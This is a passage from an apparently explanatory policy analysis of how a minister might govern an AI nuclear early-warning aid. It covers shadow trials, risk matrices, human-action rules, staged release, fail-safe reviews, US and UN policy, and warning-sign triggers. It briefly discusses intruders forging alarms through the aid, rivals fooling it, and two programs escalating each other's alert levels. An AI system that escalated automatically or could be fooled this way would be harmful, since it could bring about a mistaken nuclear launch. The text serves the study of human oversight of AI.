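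The burden of proof should then fall on both sides. The contractor has the software and the test data, so it should have to show that the aid meets a standard the minister has set in advance. Officials who want to skip the trial because a rival is ahead should have to show what the rival has built and how the aid would help against it. Rio's wording also applies to their fear, so uncertainty about the rival is no reason to put off cheap preparations. The military could install the aid's equipment and train crews during the trial, then field the aid within weeks if the result is good.

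## Setting conditions for deployment and watching for warning signs

Suppose the minister orders a shadow trial and intends to field the warning aid if it does well. In three years she may have left office, and the officers using the aid may have commanders who never read the risk assessment. Her judgement will guide them only if she has turned it into rules about who may use the aid, which checks must stay in place and what would make the government withdraw it.

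### From a risk rating to a rule

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose a way to take this step for autonomous weapons. They borrow a scheme from climate science in which the size of a risk depends on four factors. The hazard is the source of possible harm, such as a weapon that picks its own targets. Exposure means the people and things within its reach. Vulnerability is whatever makes them easy to harm. For example, soldiers may not have trained with the weapon, or civilians may be unable to leave the area. Response means the measures that limit the harm, such as remote deactivation or outside audits.

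For the warning aid, the hazard is a false alarm, and the people exposed include everyone who might die in a mistaken launch or the retaliation. A launch-on-warning policy makes them more vulnerable because it leaves little time to discover the mistake. Separate sensor displays are part of the response. Under this scheme, the software is therefore only one of several things the minister can change.

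Blanchard and colleagues then rate each risk with a matrix. Likelihood runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain).

| Severity | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
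| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

They offer the matrix as a starting point and acknowledge that risk matrices have many critics. Its bands are far too wide for nuclear warning. An accidental launch with a yearly probability of 19 per cent would get the same "low" rating as one with a probability of 1 in 10 million. In the earlier illustration, safeguards that depended on the aid raised the risk from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, but this matrix would rate both risks "low". An analyst would need much narrower bands at the low end and a severity level above "major".

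Two analysts might also place the same system in different boxes. To reduce this problem, Blanchard and colleagues want each rating to show whether the knowledge behind it is strong, medium or weak. A low probability based on weak knowledge can then count the same as a higher one based on strong knowledge. In the matrix, moving a major harm one column to the right changes its rating from low to high. A long trial might give the minister strong knowledge of how often the aid mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, but her knowledge of how a head of government would react to a false alarm will stay weak. She could forbid anyone to field the aid on a favourable rating unless the knowledge about its errors and its users is strong.

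### Whose tolerance counts

A rating does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues suggest weighing the principle that a weapon threatens against the interest it serves, using a formula from legal theory:

(interference with the principle × weight of the principle) / (importance of the benefit × weight of the interest)

A high result favours protecting the principle. If the aid's interference with people's safety from accidental war scores 4, its benefit to national defence scores 2, and both carry equal weight, the result is 2. If the cabinet gives national defence twice the weight, the result falls to 1 and the two sides balance. Blanchard and colleagues decline to propose values because people could see them as arbitrary. People can use the formula to find where they disagree, but not to settle the disagreement.

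They want an international forum of armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to discuss how much risk to tolerate, though they admit it is hard to define the community that should decide. A cabinet deciding alone would probably tolerate too much risk. If, again as an illustration, a mistaken launch and the retaliation would kill ten million people abroad and ten million at home, ministers who consider only their own citizens would count half the harm. Their country would also receive most of the benefit of better warning.

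No government will show an international forum how its warning system works, but a forum could still debate what share of false alarms officers can acceptably believe. Reviewers with security clearance could then check whether the aid meets that standard. The minister can also ask herself whether she would be content for the rival to field an identical aid on the same evidence. If not, she is probably accepting a risk for foreigners that she would refuse for her own people.

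### Conditions for using the aid

The strictest condition bans AI from some functions. For example, the government could rule that no AI program may issue a launch order, change the alert level or declare an attack. This blocks the most direct route to accidental war, in which a program's error leads to a launch without anyone judging it. It is hard to decide where the ban ends. An aid that shows "97 per cent" has not declared an attack, but a frightened officer may treat it as if it had. A contractor could also put AI into a program that cleans up the radar signal before the aid receives it. The minister could avoid both problems by defining the ban by its effect, so that no warning may leave the centre based only on a program's output.

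Under a rule of positive human action, nothing happens unless a person acts, while under a veto the process continues unless a person stops it. Suppose, for illustration, that officers are too distracted to respond to 1 alarm in 20. Under a veto, those alarms reach the head of government unchecked. Under a rule of positive action they go no further, although a real attack might go unreported. The rule blocks automatic escalation, including the spiral in which two programs raise their alert levels in response to each other. It fails if officers confirm every alarm out of habit because the aid has always been right. To prevent this, officers could be required to enter their own estimate from the original sensor readings before the aid shows its percentage. This might take a minute, but it would give the head of government an independent second opinion.

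Independent information channels protect against common-cause failure and against an intruder who forges an alarm through the aid, but a second channel can gradually stop working as a check while formally remaining in place. An engineer may upgrade the radar with the aid's software to save money, or a commander may stop training officers to read the older displays. Switching the aid off for one shift a month would show whether officers can manage without it and would maintain their skills.

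A shadow trial stops the government from fielding an aid that does badly on real data. It can fail if officers hear about the aid's output, because their reports then don't show how they would have judged without it. Officials may also end the trial on a fixed date whatever it has found, so the minister should write down the pass mark before it starts. If the contractor replaces the model, the trial has to begin again.

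Staged release limits the harm from faults that the trial missed. The aid might go first to one of four watches in peacetime, then to all four, and only later into use during crises. While only one watch uses it, the aid can add only about a quarter of the risk it would add if all four did. Unlike a shadow trial, staged release also shows how officers behave when they can see the output. But peacetime use reveals little about how the aid would affect a crisis, and commanders will be most eager to skip a stage when a crisis begins. The minister could prevent this by ruling beforehand that nobody may advance a stage during a crisis.

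The mildest condition is the power to withdraw the aid once a fault is known, to prevent further harm. This power is of little use if officers can no longer work without the aid or the government has scrapped the older equipment. Switching the aid off should be much easier than switching it back on. For example, any watch officer could turn it off without fear of punishment, but only the minister could approve its return, after an outside review.

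Milder conditions are still needed alongside a strict one. A complete ban on automatic launch does not protect against an officer who believes a false alarm, but independent displays might let her discover the error.

### Checklists and fail-safe reviews

Someone then has to check that people follow the conditions. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* gives governments a checklist for nuclear command. It covers AI along with technologies such as deepfakes and cyber weapons, and pairs each recommended safeguard with open-ended questions. For example, the safeguards against malfunction include back-up systems that run in parallel and procedures for taking over by hand, and they come with a question about how robust the back-ups are. Other questions cover cyberattacks, automation bias and training.

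One of the most useful questions on the checklist is whether a state has measurable indicators that its staff rely too much on the technology, because a government cannot answer it well without collecting data. Many of the others are about how "comprehensive" or "effective" a programme is, and an official could answer them confidently without any data. The checklist sets no pass mark, and each state grades itself. The minister's analyst could improve on it by replacing questions with measurements. For example, she could record how many staged false alarms officers accept as real after training, instead of asking whether the training covers automation bias.

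An outside review is harder to satisfy. One kind, the fail-safe review, is an independent, periodic examination of how nuclear use could happen by accident, by mistake or without authorization. In September 2026 Isabelle Williams argued for a new kind of review in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. Williams thinks promises of human control are insufficient because AI can shape a nuclear decision through intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, long before anyone considers a launch. Past reviewers may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. AI may make all three assumptions false.

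Williams also observes that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review team therefore needs both kinds of expertise. It also has to examine equipment that the government does not label as nuclear. For the warning aid, reviewers could start from the screen in front of the head of government and trace each item back to its source, noting every AI program on the way. This would reveal whether two supposedly independent channels pass through the same program.

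The main weakness of a periodic review is its timing. If reviewers come every five years and the contractor updates the aid every year, they will examine only one version in five. Each major update should therefore prompt its own smaller review. Governments can also ignore a secret report. The minister could guard against this by letting the reviewers suspend use of the aid until she has answered their findings in writing.

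### What American rules require

Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 states as national policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The section sets no test that an AI system has to pass. It focuses on the weapons, the orders and their execution, so an AI decision aid that misled a president before the decision could arguably comply.

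Autonomous weapons fall under a separate policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and it would not apply to the warning aid, which is not a weapon. Because the directive is departmental policy rather than law, the board that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy set up to waive non-statutory requirements could, in principle, set parts of it aside.

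### When rivals have to act together

The safety of the minister's people depends on the rival's warning system as well as her own. Suppose states A and B can each field a fast warning aid. Each aid raises the yearly risk from a mistaken war by 10 millionths for both populations and cuts its owner's risk from a surprise attack by 15 millionths. The table shows the change in A's total risk, in millionths. All the numbers are illustrative.

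| | B does not field | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| A does not field | 0 | +10 |
| A fields | −5 | +5 |

Fielding its system leaves A better off by 5 millionths whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. If both field their systems, each ends up 5 millionths worse off than if neither had. Two governments that each assess the risk carefully but separately can therefore reach a result both want to avoid.

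Many restraints do not have this problem. If the aid added 20 millionths and saved only 15, A should refuse it whatever B did. The minister needs the rival's cooperation only for restraints that would leave her own state worse off if the rival did not do the same.

### Pledges of human control

Nuclear-armed states have mostly cooperated by promising to keep humans in control. On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes this statement and a French and British promise of human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

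The difference matters for the warning aid because the American and Chinese wording covers only the decision, so it would permit fully automated warning as long as a leader made the final choice. The French and British wording also covers the information the leader receives. The United States has made this broader promise too, but not jointly with China.

The number of states that have pledged human control depends on what counts as a pledge. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not expressed a clear official stance on AI and nuclear weapons. That leaves at most five nuclear-armed states with a clear pledge: the United States, China, France, Britain and Pakistan. A count of seven would have to include two of the other four, based on vaguer or more recent statements.

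Even clear pledges are hard to verify, partly because states use the same words differently. According to Su and colleagues, China uses "nuclear command, control and communications" mainly for the software in its technical command systems, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for everything from situational awareness to force management. Secret code in these systems is also as hard to inspect as the code in submarine-tracking software. Human control depends on what people do during a few minutes of a crisis, and outside observers can't distinguish an officer who always accepts the program's answer from one who checks it and agrees.

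Measures that give people time are easier to verify. A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles cannot launch within minutes, whatever its software recommends. American and Russian inspectors have experience with this kind of check from counting warheads on each other's missiles under New START.

### What governments agreed in 2025 and 2026

The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, on 1 December 2025. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice. The Assembly's First Committee had approved the draft on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against the draft,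 according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, notes that all the nuclear weapons states abstained or voted against the resolution. For some of them, the resolution's demand resembles their own stated policy, so their votes do not show that they reject human control. They may have objected to other countries supervising how they run their nuclear forces. The 118 votes in favour are weak evidence of progress, because the states that cast them have no say over the systems concerned. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step whose effect is limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

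The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons separately called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference where the parties made this appeal, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

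A broader resolution on military AI did better in the First Committee in 2025, passing by 166 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. It led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026) describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, postponed from September 2025, took place in Spain in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

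Talks on autonomous weapons have come closer to producing rules. Nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. On 21 November governments extended the talks for two years and committed to developing regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement left open whether the rules will be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this weakness to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Even a binding treaty would probably not cover the warning aid.

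### Restraint, limits and confidence-building

Without a binding agreement, the minister can restrain her own forces, seek limits that the rival also accepts, or try to reduce mistrust. Unilateral restraint needs neither negotiation nor verification, so it suits measures that benefit her state even if the rival does nothing, such as independent displays and a shadow trial. Refusing a useful aid is a harder case. In the illustrative table, A's risk rises by 10 millionths if it refuses the aid while B fields one, compared with 5 millionths if both field one. The rival may also not believe that she has held back.

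A reciprocal limit could spare both states that outcome if cheating is likely enough to come to light. Suppose both agree not to field, and B would field its own aid if it caught A cheating. Cheating then changes A's risk by −5 if B doesn't notice and +5 if it does, while keeping the agreement leaves the risk at 0. If *d* is the chance of detection, the expected result of cheating is

−5(1 − *d*) + 5*d* = 10*d* − 5

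Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once *d* is greater than one half. Inspectors do not have to catch every violation, but their chance of finding a forbidden program in a secret command centre may be far below half. Limits on alert levels or on where warheads are kept are more promising because they concern things inspectors can count.

Confidence-building measures make a rival less likely to assume the worst, though they restrict nothing. The minister could announce the shadow trial, explain that officers will not see the output, and agree with the rival on a telephone procedure for alarms that either side suspects came from software. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify together which features of AI systems they find destabilising. These measures can fail if the rival takes the announcement for deception or uses the details to fool the aid. Disclosing procedures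 but not technical data reduces the risk that the rival will fool the aid.

The minister should begin with the unilateral measures that make her own state safer, and tell the rival about them. If negotiations become possible, she should give priority to a limit on alert levels over a limit on software, because she could check whether the rival was keeping to the alert limit.

### Warning signs and what they should trigger

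Safeguards can weaken over the years without anyone deciding to abandon them. The minister needs signs that would reveal this before a disaster. Before the aid enters service, she should attach an action to each sign, because officials will be tempted to explain bad signs away once officers depend on the aid. The thresholds and deadlines in the table are illustrative.

| Warning sign | Where it would appear | Action for the warning aid |
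|---|---|---|
| A false alarm from the aid gets past the officers | Incident log | Suspend the aid the same day, pending an outside review |
| Officers accept five or more of 60 staged false alarms in a year | Test results | Go back one stage and retrain the officers |
| Someone removes an independent display or a second officer's check | Equipment plans, duty rosters | Suspend the aid until the check is back |
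| The time allowed for assessing an alarm gets shorter | Orders, exercise records | Bar the aid from crisis use until the analyst has recalculated the risk |
| The minister's own government adopts launch on warning | Nuclear doctrine | Return to a shadow trial and make a new decision |
| The rival adopts launch on warning or shortens its alert times | Intelligence, public doctrine | Contact the rival and review the aid within a month, without skipping a stage |

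Raising the threshold for staged false alarms reduces needless retraining but makes a real change in officers' behaviour harder to detect. Suppose officers normally accept 1 in 20 of these alarms. In about 18 per cent of years they would accept five or more out of 60 by chance, and with a threshold of five the minister would retrain them needlessly. A threshold of seven would reduce such mistakes to 3 per cent of years. But if the officers' true acceptance rate had doubled to 1 in 10, a threshold of seven would detect the change in only 39 per cent of years, compared with 73 per cent for a threshold of five. Because retraining costs little, the lower threshold is better here. The minister might choose a higher one if the action were to scrap the aid.

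A single false alarm that gets past the officers calls for a much stronger response. It shows that at least two safeguards failed together, and the head of government may be the only safeguard left. Waiting for a second case to establish a rate would be reckless. Engineers should still investigate before concluding that the aid is to blame, since the fault might lie in a satellite.

Signs from the rival are harder to interpret. Su and colleagues report that the United States has cited China's new missile silos as evidence of a move towards launch on warning. A retired Chinese officer has said that China can react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. Some analysts think India is also building the ability to launch on warning, because it stores some missiles in canisters that allow crews to fit the warheads in advance. India has also reportedly negotiated to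 buy a long-range warning radar from Russia. Each sign has other possible explanations. New silos give an attacker more targets to destroy, and a warning radar is also useful to a government that intends to wait for an attack to land before retaliating. Nobody has yet linked AI directly to these changes.

One such sign should therefore lead to a review and a conversation with the rival, not to an automatic change in the minister's forces. Several signs together would be better evidence. If the rival installed new radars, fitted warheads to its missiles and practised launching within minutes, she would have good grounds to think it had adopted launch on warning. A false alarm on her side would then be more dangerous, because the rival might react quickly to any rise in her alert level. Her commanders would probably want to field the aid faster, so the rule against skipping stages would matter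 most then.

The people who watch for these signs should not work for the warning centre or the contractor. The fail-safe reviewers could receive the incident log and test results directly, without waiting for their next full review. A sign may still appear during a crisis, when suspending the aid seems most frightening. Officers who have worked one shift a month without the aid would at least return to displays and procedures they know.
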